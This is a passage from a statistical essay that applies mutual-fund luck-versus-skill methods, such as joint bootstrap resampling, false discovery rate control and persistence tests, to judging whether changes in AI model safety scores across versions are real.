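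Kosowski and colleagues required 60 months of data, which favours funds that did well enough to survive, while Fama and French required only eight. Changing the period had the largest effect on the percentage, and Kosowski and colleagues also found fewer outperforming managers after 1990. But joint resampling alone removed the statistical significance.

Kosowski and colleagues reported a check that does not fit this explanation neatly. They wrote that they had also tried drawing the unexplained returns for the same months across funds and that the results were almost identical, but they did not publish those results. Fama and French point out that this check still left out the passive portfolios. Funds tend to stray furthest from their benchmarks in the months when markets swing most, and a simulation loses this connection unless it draws the portfolio returns and the unexplained returns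 from the same months.

Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017), in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, applied both methods to the same UK funds, which removed the differences in period and selection. Resampling each fund separately again gave a narrower range for luck. Before fees, the top 5% of managers beat luck under that method, but none did when the same resampled months were used for all funds. After fees, the average manager did not outperform under either method.

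### Simulations where the truth is known

With real funds, nobody knows which method gives the right answer. So Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, built artificial data from real returns. They set every fund's alpha to zero, or gave a chosen share of funds a positive alpha. They then resampled months to create a new history, deleted observations so that the mix of short and long records resembled the real one, and ran each test on the result.

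Separate resampling produced far too many false alarms. In data based on 1984 to 1988, a test at the 5% level should have found skill 5% of the time when there was none. The actual rate ranged from 8.5%, when Harvey and Liu looked only at the best fund, to 23.2%, when they looked at the 90th percentile. For 1984 to 2018, some tests at the 10% level gave false alarms about 40% of the time. Drawing the unexplained returns jointly but leaving the passive returns in their historical order usually reduced the problem without solving it. This supports Fama and French's argument that all the returns should be drawn from the same months.

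Their own test had the opposite problem. When Harvey and Liu gave 5% of funds substantial skill, it detected skill at most 15% of the time at the 10% level, which is barely better than reporting skill at random 10% of the time.

Funds with short histories caused the problem. Each simulation draws one random set of months for all funds, so a fund may get more or fewer months than it really has. In one example, a fund with 23 months of data got anywhere from 11 to about 42. These excesses and shortfalls don't balance out, although Fama and French expected them to. Extra months barely change the distribution of the t-statistic, but a regression with five unknowns and only 11 months can easily produce an enormous t-statistic. These extreme values fill the top of the simulated rankings, so real skill no longer stands out.

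Harvey and Liu propose two fixes. The simpler one is to include only funds with at least 60 months of data. In the 1984–1988 simulations, this raised the chance of detecting skill from the best fund's t-statistic from 5.6% to 22.4%, with a false alarm rate close to the intended one. The other keeps funds with as little as 12 months of data but discards implausible t-statistics. For each fund, the researcher first resamples only the months when the fund existed and finds the range that holds the middle half of the resulting t-statistics. In the main simulation, the researcher then discards any t-statistic that lies outside this range by more than twice the range's width. This removed only about 15 of 2,876 funds from each simulation and brought the false alarm rate to the intended 10% for most percentiles.

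With these repairs, the evidence for skilled managers falls between that of the two original studies. But even the repaired tests miss most of the skill in many settings. In the most favourable case Harvey and Liu tried, where 10% of funds had very high skill, the detection rate was 66.3%. A test that fails to reject luck is therefore only weak evidence that luck explains everything.

In *A skeptical appraisal of the bootstrap approach in fund performance evaluation*, Zhang and Yan (2017) simulated 2,000 funds and found that the bootstrap sometimes identified superior managers even when every true alpha was zero. Joint resampling reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and the problem was especially severe when the benchmark left out a factor that affected returns. They recommend checking the result with simpler tools, such as the ratio between the variances of the real and simulated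 alphas. In their simulations without skill, this ratio stayed close to one even when the bootstrap wrongly found skill.

### From funds to model versions

A set of version comparisons has much the same structure as a set of funds:

| Fund research | Model evaluation |
|---|---|
| Fund | One version comparison |
| Month | Item |
| Passive benchmark | Older version |
| Fund's return beyond the benchmark in one month | New version's result minus the old version's on one item |
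| Alpha | Average difference in score |
| t-statistic of alpha | *z*-score of the difference |
| No skill | No change in true score |

The old and new versions answered the same items, so the evaluator can subtract one version's scores from the other's instead of running the regression used in fund research. Adjusting a safety score for capability would need a regression again. Items also have no natural order, so the evaluator does not have to account for one result affecting the next, as fund researchers do with monthly returns.

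Suppose a developer trains 12 candidate versions from one original model, and all 13 models answer the same 200 harmful requests once. The evaluator can arrange the results in a table with a row for each request and a column for each candidate. Each cell is the candidate's result minus the original's. Following the steps above, the evaluator calculates each column's average and *z*-score, then subtracts the average from every cell in the column. The evaluator then draws 200 rows with replacement and recalculates the 12 *z*-scores. After repeating the draw and recalculation 10,000 times, the evaluator compares the real *z*-scores with the simulated ones.

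Drawing whole rows is equivalent to drawing the same months for all funds. It matters here because all the candidates are compared with the same original model. Suppose none of them truly differs from the original, and answer noise gives each score a standard error of 1.5 points. (Item noise cancels if each candidate has the same true refusal probability as the original on every item.) The standard error of each difference is then about 2.1 points. If the original happens to score 3 points too low, nearly all the candidates will appear safer, by about 3 points on average, and two or three of the improvements will typically be significant.

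The 12 comparisons are not independent, because the original's bad run affects all of them. The standard error of the average gain is therefore √(1.5² + 1.5²/12), or about 1.6 points, and luck would produce an average change of at least 3 points about 5% of the time. If the evaluator resampled each column separately, the standard error would come out as 2.1/√12, or 0.6 points. A gain of 3 points would be nearly five times that, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that luck almost never produces one. Joint resampling accounts for the dependence because a request that the original failed by chance raises every candidate's result in the same row.

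Two successive changes are also correlated because both depend on the middle version's score. A lucky score for that version exaggerates both the gain before it and the loss after it. If all three versions have the same amount of noise, the errors in the two changes have a correlation of −0.5. A lucky score for GPT-5.4 could therefore explain part of the pattern in OpenAI's April table, where GPT-5.4 gained 2.6 points on self-harm and GPT-5.5 lost 2.8. Joint resampling would account for this correlation, but it needs the results for each conversation, which OpenAI has not published.

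The nine categories in that table presumably contain different conversations, so evaluators should draw conversations separately within each category but use the same draw for every version. If a test includes translations of the same request, evaluators should draw them together.

### What evaluators already do

Several recent evaluations use parts of this method. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading context affects models, draws groups of related items 10,000 times and applies each draw to all models and conditions. *M-SQE* (2026), which covers the skills that AI agents use, averages repeated runs within each task before resampling tasks, so that reruns do not count as new evidence. An evaluator with several runs per item should likewise average them before resampling items.

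Subtracting the estimate to simulate results with no real differences is also an established step. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) measures how models respond to altered French text. It compares each observed difference with bootstrap differences centred on zero, then tightens the threshold to allow for the number of comparisons.

Other work uses resampling to judge many comparisons together. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports a difference of 2.485 points with two 95% intervals. The ordinary interval runs from 2.311 to 2.662. The other runs from 2.084 to 2.886 and is more than twice as wide because it allows for the largest error in a whole family of comparisons. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of the code they write, comes closer to testing whether all the differences could be luck. It uses a shuffle test to check whether the models differ at all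 before looking for differences between particular pairs. The test statistic is the spread of the models' estimated strengths, which is similar in spirit to comparing the spread of real and simulated alphas.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a statistical framework for leaderboards, may be the method most similar to the fund test. It treats the results as a table of tasks and models, allows any dependence between models on the same task, and resamples tasks. Its aim is partly different, since it estimates the probability that a model would place at each rank on a fresh set of tasks, while the fund test estimates what the ranking would look like if no fund had any skill.

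Nobody appears to have published a study applying the complete fund test to the safety scores of successive model versions. Joint resampling, centring on zero and averaging repeated runs are established practice. Comparing the full ranking of version differences with simulated rankings, and adding changes of known size to estimate the size of real ones, are still proposals. An evaluator who wants to use these two methods should first check the false alarm rate on data where nothing has changed, as Harvey and Liu did.

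### Where the analogy is weaker

That check is much easier for models than for funds, because a developer can run the same model twice, as in Kaplan's 40 comparisons of models with themselves. If the bootstrap finds real changes in such data much more often than intended, something is wrong with the bootstrap. The developer can also collect new data by rerunning a test or writing more items, which is often more useful than a sophisticated analysis of the existing data.

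The bootstrap can only measure variation between items. If the judge became stricter between versions, or the new version ran on different servers, every comparison could shift in the same direction, and resampling items would make the shift look real. Such a shift is equivalent to the missing factor that caused Zhang and Yan's worst results.

Short tests could have the same problem as short fund histories. If an evaluator pools all categories and draws items from the whole pool, a category with 20 items will get a different number each time, often fewer than 15. The evaluator can easily avoid this by always drawing 20 items from that category. But fixing the number of items does not help when nearly all the answers are the same.

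If the extremism score in OpenAI's April table came from 53 prompts, GPT-5.4 answered all of them acceptably and GPT-5.5 failed four. Subtracting the average change from each prompt's change leaves only two values, one for the four prompts that changed and one for the other 49. In 1.6% of draws, none of the four appears, so all 53 values are identical, the standard error is zero and the *z*-score is infinite. In another 6.8% of draws, exactly one of the four appears, and the *z*-score is 3. Under the usual bell curve, luck should produce a *z*-score of 3 or more only about 0.1% of the time.

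For this category alone, the bootstrap works reasonably well. About 9% of draws are at least as extreme as the real result, which is close to the 12.5% from the exact sign test and more accurate than the 4% from the usual formula. It works less well when the evaluator uses the largest *z*-score across many categories. With five categories like this one, at least 35% of simulations would contain a *z*-score of 3 or more, so a real change of that size in a large category would not stand out. Short histories weakened Fama and French's test in the same way. Harvey and Liu's rule for discarding implausible values might help, but nobody has calibrated it for safety scores. It is simpler to analyse such categories separately with the sign test.

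If both versions have perfect scores, there is nothing to resample. Very low scores cause similar problems. *XREPOTEST* (2026), which tests whether models can write software tests in several languages, found that bootstrap results were less stable for weaker models in settings with low pass rates, where a few passes make a large difference.

### Nine comparisons instead of thousands

Fama and French could detect a small amount of skill because they had so many funds. They estimated the spread in true alphas at 1.25% a year, little more than a third of the typical standard error. System cards usually have dozens of comparisons at most. With nine comparisons, the 99th percentile is meaningless, and the largest *z*-score can depend on a single unusual result.

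A better choice for a small set is the sum of the squared *z*-scores, which uses every comparison. If nothing has changed and the comparisons are independent, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution whose average is the number of comparisons. For nine comparisons, it exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. If the true changes are typically as large as the standard errors, this test will reject luck about half the time with nine comparisons and 98% of the time with 60. If the true changes are only a third as large as the standard errors or slightly more, as for funds, the test will reject luck less than 20% of the time even with 60 comparisons.

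This test also gives a rough answer for OpenAI's April table without the individual results. By Wang's rule, the variance of a paired difference is about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the average of the two scores and *n* is the number of conversations. If *n* is the same in every category, the squared *z*-scores for the nine changes from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 add up to about 0.29 × *n*, which passes the threshold of 16.9 when *n* is about 60.

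More than half of that sum comes from extremism, where the approximation is poor. Without extremism, luck becomes an unlikely explanation once each category has about 115 conversations. If we also leave out hate, that minimum rises to about 200. All these numbers double if the versions answered separate conversations. The real categories probably differ in size, since the scores suggest 53 prompts for extremism and more than 800 answers for nonviolent illicit behaviour. If most categories had at least a few hundred conversations, the nine changes are very unlikely to all be luck.

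This fits OpenAI's wording, which implies that at least one regression was significant, but it does not show which changes are real or how many.

The hypothesis that nothing has changed is less plausible for models than for funds. Before costs, active investors as a group cannot beat the market, because one investor's gain is another's loss, so zero is a natural starting point for alpha. Developers change a model deliberately, so a new version's true score will almost never be exactly the same as the old one's. With enough test items, an evaluator could reject the hypothesis of no change for nearly any pair of versions.

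Estimating the size of the true changes is therefore more informative than testing whether they are all zero, and the variance formula for funds gives a simple way to do it. Suppose a system card has 60 comparisons, the differences vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and each has a standard error of 2 points. The true changes then have a standard deviation of about √(2.5² − 2²), or 1.5 points. Most of the variance is luck, and the true change behind a reported gain of 3 points is probably smaller than 3 points.

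## How many of the reported changes are false discoveries

An evaluator needs a rule for declaring individual changes real, and some idea of how often the rule is wrong, because knowing how much true scores typically changed does not show which rows of a system card to believe. Two error rates are commonly used. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of comparisons. The false discovery rate is the expected share of declared changes that are false alarms, where the share counts as zero if the rule declares no changes.

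The chance of at least one false alarm and the share of findings that are false can give very different impressions of the same results. *Robust Mutual Fund Selection with False Discovery Rate Control* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 100 funds, ten of which have real stock-picking ability. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will pass four or five of the other 90 by luck. If it also finds all ten skilled funds, nearly a third of the list was lucky. If its power is only 50%, it finds five skilled funds, and about half the list was lucky. The chance of at least one false alarm is 99% in both cases, so it is little help in judging how far an investor can trust the list.

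The simplest way to limit the family-wise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 60 comparisons, a difference needs a p-value below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, which means it must exceed 3.34 standard errors instead of 1.96. This makes sense for a developer who wants to announce an improvement in one particular category, where a single false claim would mislead people. It is very strict for a developer who only wants to know which of 60 changes to investigate and can accept a few false ones if most are real.

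### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a rule that limits the false discovery rate instead. Zhao, Sun and Feng (2026), in *Optimal Radial Weighting for Robust Mutual Fund Selection*, apply it to funds, but it needs only a list of p-values:

1. Choose the highest acceptable false discovery rate, *q*.
2. Sort the *N* p-values from smallest to largest.
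3. Compare the *k*-th smallest p-value with the limit *qk*/*N*.
4. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is within its limit, and declare the *k* smallest p-values real.

Suppose a system card has ten comparisons, and *q* is 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Declared real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
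| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | No | No |

The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the evaluator declares five changes real. These include the third change, even though its p-value is above its own limit. Six changes would be significant without any correction, and only two with Bonferroni.

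To see why the limits work, suppose an evaluator declares every comparison with a p-value of 0.025 or less, and that five of the ten comparisons qualify. Even if none of the ten true scores had changed, the expected number of false alarms would be only 10 × 0.025 = 0.25, which is 5% of the five declared changes. The 5% is an average over many such lists. Any one list of five contains either no false alarms or at least one, which is 20% of the list.

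### Estimating how many comparisons have no true change

That calculation is pessimistic, because it allows for ten unchanged comparisons when several changes are probably real. The statistician John Storey suggested estimating the number of unchanged comparisons from the large p-values. When the true score has not changed, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of these p-values should be above 0.5. Real changes mostly produce small p-values. If we assume that every p-value above some cutoff *λ* comes from an unchanged comparison, the share of unchanged comparisons is

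*π*₀ = (number of p-values above *λ*) / (*N* × (1 − *λ*)).

In the list above, two p-values are higher than 0.5, so *π*₀ = 2 / (10 × 0.5) = 0.4. Lan and Du (2014), in *A Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing Procedure with Application to Mutual Fund Selection*, estimate the false discovery rate at any threshold *t* as *π*₀*Nt* divided by the number of p-values at or below *t*. At a threshold of 0.05 this is 0.4 × 10 × 0.05 / 6, or 3.3%, so the sixth change now counts as real too.

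With ten comparisons, this estimate is too unstable to rely on. If the p-value of 0.58 had been 0.48, the estimate of *π*₀ would have been 0.2. Its standard error is about 25 percentage points here, but would be about 6 points with 200 comparisons and less than 2 with 2,000, a typical number of funds in a finance study.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, used Storey's estimate to divide 2,076 US funds into three groups. Skilled funds have a positive true alpha after costs and unskilled funds have a negative one. In between are the zero-alpha funds, whose managers pick stocks just well enough to cover trading costs and expenses. A zero-alpha fund can still have a significant alpha by luck, and good luck is as likely as bad. At a two-sided significance level *γ*, therefore,

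share of lucky funds = *π*₀ × *γ*/2,

and the share of unlucky funds is the same. Subtracting the lucky funds from all those with significantly positive alphas leaves the skilled ones. In an example from the paper, 75% of funds have zero alpha and 2% are skilled. At the 10% level, about 5.6% of all funds would have significantly positive alphas. Luck accounts for 0.75 × 5% = 3.75%, so only about a third of the apparent stars are skilled. To estimate the total number of skilled funds rather than pick them out, Barras and colleagues use a much higher level, such as 35% or 45%, so that few skilled funds fall short of the threshold.

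For 1975 to 2006, they estimated that 75.4% of funds had zero alpha, 24.0% were unskilled and 0.6% were skilled. The skilled share had been 14.4% in early 1990 but was now statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before expenses, 9.6% of funds had a positive alpha, which suggests that management companies kept or wasted nearly all the value that good managers added.

### Two hundred version comparisons

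The same logic works for model versions. Suppose a developer makes 200 version comparisons, of which 160 have no true change and 40 are real improvements. Each real improvement has a 50% chance of reaching significance at the two-sided 5% level. On average, the results will be:

| | Appear as significant improvements | Appear as significant regressions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 real improvements | 20 | 0 |
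| 160 unchanged | 4 | 4 |
| Share that are false | 17% | 100% |

Overall, 8 of the 28 significant changes (29%) are false. This average would mislead a reader of the system card, because most of the improvements are real and all the regressions are false. Barras and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the number of results expected by chance separately for positive and negative results.

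The developer cannot see which comparisons are unchanged but can estimate how many are from the p-values. About 80 of the unchanged comparisons and 4 of the real improvements should have p-values above 0.5. Storey's estimate of the unchanged share is then 84/100, or 168 comparisons, close to the true 160. With a false-positive rate of 2.5% in each direction, chance would produce 4.2 improvements and 4.2 regressions among those 168. Subtracting these from the 24 improvements and 4 regressions observed leaves about 20 real improvements and no real regressions. This does not show which 20 of the 24 are real or identify the 20 other real improvements that missed significance.

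Stricter rules remove nearly all the false alarms, but they also remove most of the real improvements. The figures for Benjamini-Hochberg here are approximate:

| Rule | Real improvements found, out of 40 | False alarms in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level, no correction | 20 | 8 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, *q* = 20% | 13 | 3 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, *q* = 5% | 5 | fewer than 1 |
| Bonferroni | 2 | almost none |

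A *q* of 5% means something different from the usual 5% significance level, although researchers often choose it because the numbers match. If a developer can easily retest the changes the rule selects, 20% seems the better choice here. It finds more than twice as many real improvements as 5% does, and the retest can remove most of the three false ones.

### The dispute over low power

Storey's estimate assumes that real changes rarely produce large p-values. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, argue that this assumption fails badly for mutual funds, because returns are so noisy that a fund with a substantial alpha often produces a large p-value. The method then counts it as a zero-alpha fund.

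With 384 months of data, the standard error of a typical fund's alpha is about 0.115% a month, so a fund that really beats its benchmark by 2% a year still has a 20% chance of a p-value above 0.5. Storey's formula doubles the number of p-values above 0.5 to account for zero-alpha funds with p-values below it, so it misclassifies 40% of the funds that beat their benchmark by 2% a year as having zero alpha. Most funds have much shorter records, and with records of realistic length, the method misclassified 65% of the funds with alphas of 2% a year in either direction and 90% of those with alphas of 1%.

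The estimated shares can therefore be almost unrelated to the true ones. In one simulation, 6% of funds had zero alpha, 86% had an alpha of −1%, and 7.5% had an alpha of +1%. The method estimated that 80% had zero alpha and almost none had a positive alpha. Barras and colleagues found their method very accurate in their own simulations, but they gave every skilled or unskilled fund an alpha above 3% or below −3%, and every fund 384 months of data.

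Their results are also inconsistent with each other, which we can see without any simulation. If 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% must have a positive alpha before expenses, since funds charge about 1% a year on average. But the same method found that only about 10% did. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou point out that we should expect this from a method that returns "zero" whenever it can't detect a difference.

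In *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020) replied that the critics had chosen unfavourable parameters and that reasonable adjustments made the bias much smaller. Using data extended to 2018, they calculated that the method would misclassify 32%, instead of 65%, of funds with an alpha of 2%. They also defend the approach as "simple and fast" in a summary from Wermers's business school (Maryland Smith Research, 2020).

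The method looks considerably better in the reply, but it still misclassifies a third of funds with an alpha of 2%, which is a lot. The critics' main point also still holds, because the method's improvement with longer records shows that it depends on power. Both sides recommend checking how the method performs on realistic data before trusting it, especially in small samples. The safest reading of the 75% figure is that about three-quarters of funds had alphas too small to distinguish from zero with the available data.

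### Tests with few items

Many safety tests have the same weakness. Suppose a model's true refusal rate falls from 90% to 85% in every category of a system card, and each version answers a separate sample of items. No category is unchanged, so *π*₀ should be zero. With a cutoff of 0.5, Storey's method would report on average:

| Items per version in each category | Power (%) | Categories reported as unchanged (%) |
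|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 61 |
| 300 | 46 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 92 | less than 1 |

With 100 items, a developer could report that about 60% of categories had not changed even though the model had become worse in all of them. Adding more categories would not help. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou found that adding more funds did not reduce the bias, and compared this to weighing more people on a faulty scale. Longer records did help, but so slowly that even 200 years of returns were not enough in one of their simulations. Evaluators can add items much faster than funds can accumulate returns.

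Very small tests also distort the estimate. If four items changed between versions, the exact sign test can only give p-values of 0.125, 0.625 or 1. When there is no true change, the p-value is above 0.5 in 87.5% of cases instead of half. Storey's formula would then put the share of unchanged comparisons at 175%. Benjamini-Hochberg avoids this problem because it never estimates that share, and p-values that are too large only make it more conservative. It is the better choice for a system card with many small tests or near-perfect scores.

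### Comparing several models at once

The number of pairwise tests grows quickly with the number of models. Four models form six pairs, and 20 models form 190. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level gave at least one false alarm in 19.2% of simulations. A Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%.

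Mandujano Reyes recommends first using a repeated-measures analysis of variance to test whether the models differ at all, and comparing pairs only if the result is significant. This test compares the spread between the models' averages with the noise that remains after accounting for each question's difficulty. The bootstrap test from fund research has a similar role for changes between versions. The analysis of variance gave false alarms in 5.2% of the simulations. On real data from six small open models and 1,497 questions, it found clear differences. Five of the 15 pairs were significant before correction and three after. One of those three had a p-value of 0.0034 in a slightly different analysis, just above the corrected limit of 0.0033, so it is unclear whether that pair differs.

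A test across all models can find a significant difference even when no two models differ significantly from each other. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested models in ten areas, including self-harm, privacy and misinformation. Average scores ranged from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The overall difference was significant (*p* = 0.04), but no pair differed significantly after a Tukey correction, which accounts for comparing all 190 pairs. Contreras suggests that the sample of ten area scores per model was too small.

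Much of the problem seems to lie in the analysis instead. Average scores ranged from 95.7% on misinformation to 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Contreras used a form of the test that treats this variation between areas as noise, although every model faced the same areas. The published statistics imply that two models had to differ by about 41 points for the difference to be significant. A paired comparison, area by area, would reduce this to about 21 points, making the 34-point gap between the best and worst models significant. Evaluators who find no significant differences after a correction should therefore check that they used pairing before they blame the correction.

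Checking results repeatedly also multiplies the number of tests. Evaluators often watch scores come in and stop when the difference looks clear, but each check is another opportunity for a difference to appear by chance. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally good models and checked the ranking 200 times during the evaluation. Standard methods that corrected for the number of model pairs produced at least one false result in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test, compared with less than 4% when the ranking was checked once.

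Their alternative works like a series of bets. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, on every item, bets a fixed share of it that model A will score higher than model B. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however often anyone checks. Khosravi and Huo combine the bets on all pairs to rule out whole rankings, and report only statements that hold in every remaining ranking. In the simulation with 200 checks, this produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

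In exchange, the method has lower power at an early planned check, but by the halfway point it did about as well as the best standard method on real leaderboard data. Stopping early can also save a lot of computing. Establishing which of 395 models belonged in the top three on one benchmark took only 6.2% of the full evaluation. But the method requires a fixed set of models, so it would not cover a developer who keeps adding new candidates until one looks safer.

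### What counts as one family

Every correction depends on which comparisons the evaluator groups together. OpenAI's April table covers four versions and nine categories, so an evaluator could group all 54 pairs of versions within categories, the 27 changes between successive versions, or only the nine changes from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. A useful rule is to include every comparison that could have led to the same claim. OpenAI's statement about regressions in GPT-5.5 concerns the nine latest changes, so those are a natural group to correct together.

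To estimate roughly how a correction would affect the nine changes, we can assume 200 conversations in each category, except the two whose size we can estimate from the scores. Three changes would then be significant when tested individually: the declines on hate, self-harm and nonviolent illicit behaviour. With a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%, only the decline on hate would remain significant. With 300 conversations instead of 200, the decline on self-harm would too. The true counts may be quite different, but this shows that "not statistically significant" can depend on whether OpenAI applied a correction, and we can't tell from the card whether it did.

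A badly chosen family can also make false discoveries more likely. Suppose a developer combines ten safety comparisons with 30 capability comparisons, and the new version is so much more capable that all 30 have p-values close to zero. With Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%, the limit for the next-smallest p-value is 0.05 × 31/40, or about 0.039. If no true safety score has changed, the developer has about a one in three chance of declaring at least one safety change real. The false discovery rate for the whole list remains very low because most of the declared changes are real capability gains, but every declared safety change is false. Safety comparisons should therefore be corrected as a separate family.

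A correction for multiple comparisons should also count the comparisons that the developer made but did not publish. If a developer tries five settings and reports only the one with the largest safety gain, correcting for the published comparisons alone is too weak. Outsiders can't check how many comparisons were made, so it helps if developers list the ones they plan before they see the results.

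### Correlated comparisons

Comparisons that share a version, a judge or a set of items tend to produce false alarms together. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, six correlated tests gave at least one false alarm 19.2% of the time, compared with 26.5% for six independent tests. The average number of false alarms is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 in both cases, but correlation concentrates them in fewer simulations. A simulation with any false alarms therefore has about 1.6 on average, compared with 1.1 for independent tests.

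This bunching makes the false discovery rate a less reliable guide to any single list. In the extreme case that Barras and colleagues describe, all funds have zero alpha and their errors are perfectly correlated. All the p-values are then identical, so Storey's method will conclude either that every fund has zero alpha or that none does. Barras and colleagues were not very worried about correlation in practice, because it averaged only 0.08 between funds and their estimates stayed accurate in simulations with realistic correlations. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou estimated the correlations in more detail and found that correlation made the estimates about five times as variable. When the true share of zero-alpha funds was 75%, the estimated share was above 90% in more than a quarter of their samples, even with large alphas.

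A version of Benjamini-Hochberg works under any form of correlation, but it is very conservative. It divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*, which is about 2.9 for ten comparisons. In the list of ten p-values above, only the smallest would still count as real.

Lan and Du estimate the hidden influences on returns that many funds share, subtract them as a nuisance, and apply Storey's method to what is left. Copying this directly for model versions would be a poor idea, because if a new version improves in every category at once, the shared improvement may be the effect the developer wanted to measure. The shared improvement may also come from a more lenient judge, which the developer can check by rerunning the old version with the new judge.

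### Treating regressions differently from improvements

Corrections for multiple testing make it harder to declare any change real, which protects readers from exaggerated claims of improvement but also makes it easier for a developer to report that nothing got worse. If a difference has a standard error of 2 points, a drop of 4 points is significant when tested alone. With a Bonferroni correction for 60 comparisons, the drop would have to be about 6.7 points, so a developer could make a regression statistically insignificant by adding more categories to the system card.

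*False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (Harvey and Liu, 2020) offers a method that accounts for both false and missed discoveries. Harvey and Liu point out that an investor might consider hiring an unskilled manager five times as costly as missing a skilled one, and that standard corrections don't allow for such a judgement. They create artificial histories by resampling real returns. In these histories, an assumed share of funds, chosen from the best performers, keep their measured alphas, and the rest have an alpha of zero. The researcher can then count the false and missed discoveries at any threshold and choose the threshold that gives the preferred balance.

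An evaluator could do the same with version comparisons by resampling items. But the largest measured changes usually overstate the true changes, so the simulated changes may be too easy to detect. The assumed share of real changes is also partly a guess, and Harvey and Liu recommend trying several values.

A simple calculation shows how much the costs matter. Suppose that 40 of 200 comparisons are real regressions, each 1.96 standard errors in size, and the other 160 are unchanged. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

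| Cost of a false alarm compared with a missed regression | Threshold (standard errors) | Regressions found, out of 40 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as high | 2.5 | 12 | 1 |
| Equal | 1.7 | 24 | 7 |
| One-fifth as high | 0.9 | 35 | 31 |

For a safety regression, the last row is often the most realistic, because a false alarm only leads to another round of testing, while a missed regression can reach millions of users. The developer should therefore use new items to retest any category that fell by more than 0.9 standard errors. It should not announce all 66 flagged categories as regressions, because nearly half will turn out to be unchanged.

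The best threshold also depends on how common regressions are. If only four of the 200 comparisons were real regressions, and missed regressions and false alarms were weighted as before, the best threshold would be about 2.1 standard errors. It would catch one or two of the four regressions and produce three false alarms. This threshold is close to the uncorrected 1.96 and far below the 3.7 that a Bonferroni correction would require.

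## Does a measured gain appear again? Persistence and the selection of winners

The most striking changes on a system card usually shrink when a developer retests them, because some were partly due to luck. Persistence, the degree to which a measured advantage appears again in new data, is therefore a useful check on a gain, even when its standard error may be wrong. Finance researchers have studied the persistence of fund returns for decades, and their results show that it is easy to misread both a gain that repeats and one that vanishes.

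### Last year's best funds

Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, studied 1,892 US funds from 1962 to 1993, including those that had closed. Each 1 January, he sorted the funds into ten groups by their return over the previous year. He then calculated what an investor would have earned by holding each group for the next year.

In the year used for sorting, the top group's return was 24 percentage points above the bottom group's. In the following year, the gap was about 8 points. A third of the difference therefore persisted, which might suggest a good deal of skill. Carhart then worked out where the 8 points came from:

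| Source of the gap in the following year | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Size, value and momentum of the shares held | 4.6 |
| Differences in funds' expenses | 0.7 |
| Differences in trading costs | 1.0 |
| Unexplained | about 1.7 |

Momentum was the largest of these. Shares that did well last year tend to keep doing well for a while, and the top funds held many of them. Carhart found little sign that the managers had planned this. With so many funds, some will hold last year's winning shares by accident and profit for another year by keeping them. Nearly all of the unexplained part came from the worst funds, which kept doing badly. Only 0.1 points of the gap between the top group and the second-worst group remained unexplained.

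Individual funds rarely stayed on top. More than 80% of the top group dropped out of it each year, compared with the 90% that chance alone would produce. Carhart also ranked funds by their alpha over three years, and 17% of the top group then kept their place. He interpreted this cautiously because he had used the same benchmark to rank the funds and to evaluate them afterwards. Any flaw in the benchmark would affect both measurements. Evaluators have the same problem with judges. If a judge favours the new version's style of refusal, the gain will reappear in every retest that uses this judge.

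Carhart's result did not hold in later data. Choi and Zhao (2020), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced it for the period he studied, finding a gap of 0.75% a month between the top and bottom groups. For 1994 to 2018, the gap was 0.27% a month and no longer statistically significant.

Measured persistence can depend heavily on the period. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, followed 505 US funds that were in the top quarter in 2021. None stayed there in each of the next four years, but chance would have left only about two. Of the funds in the top half in 2021, 7.9% stayed there for all four years, slightly more than the 6.25% expected by chance. Persistence looked strong over a shorter, later period, when 33% of the top quarter in 2023 stayed there for the next two years, about five times the chance rate.

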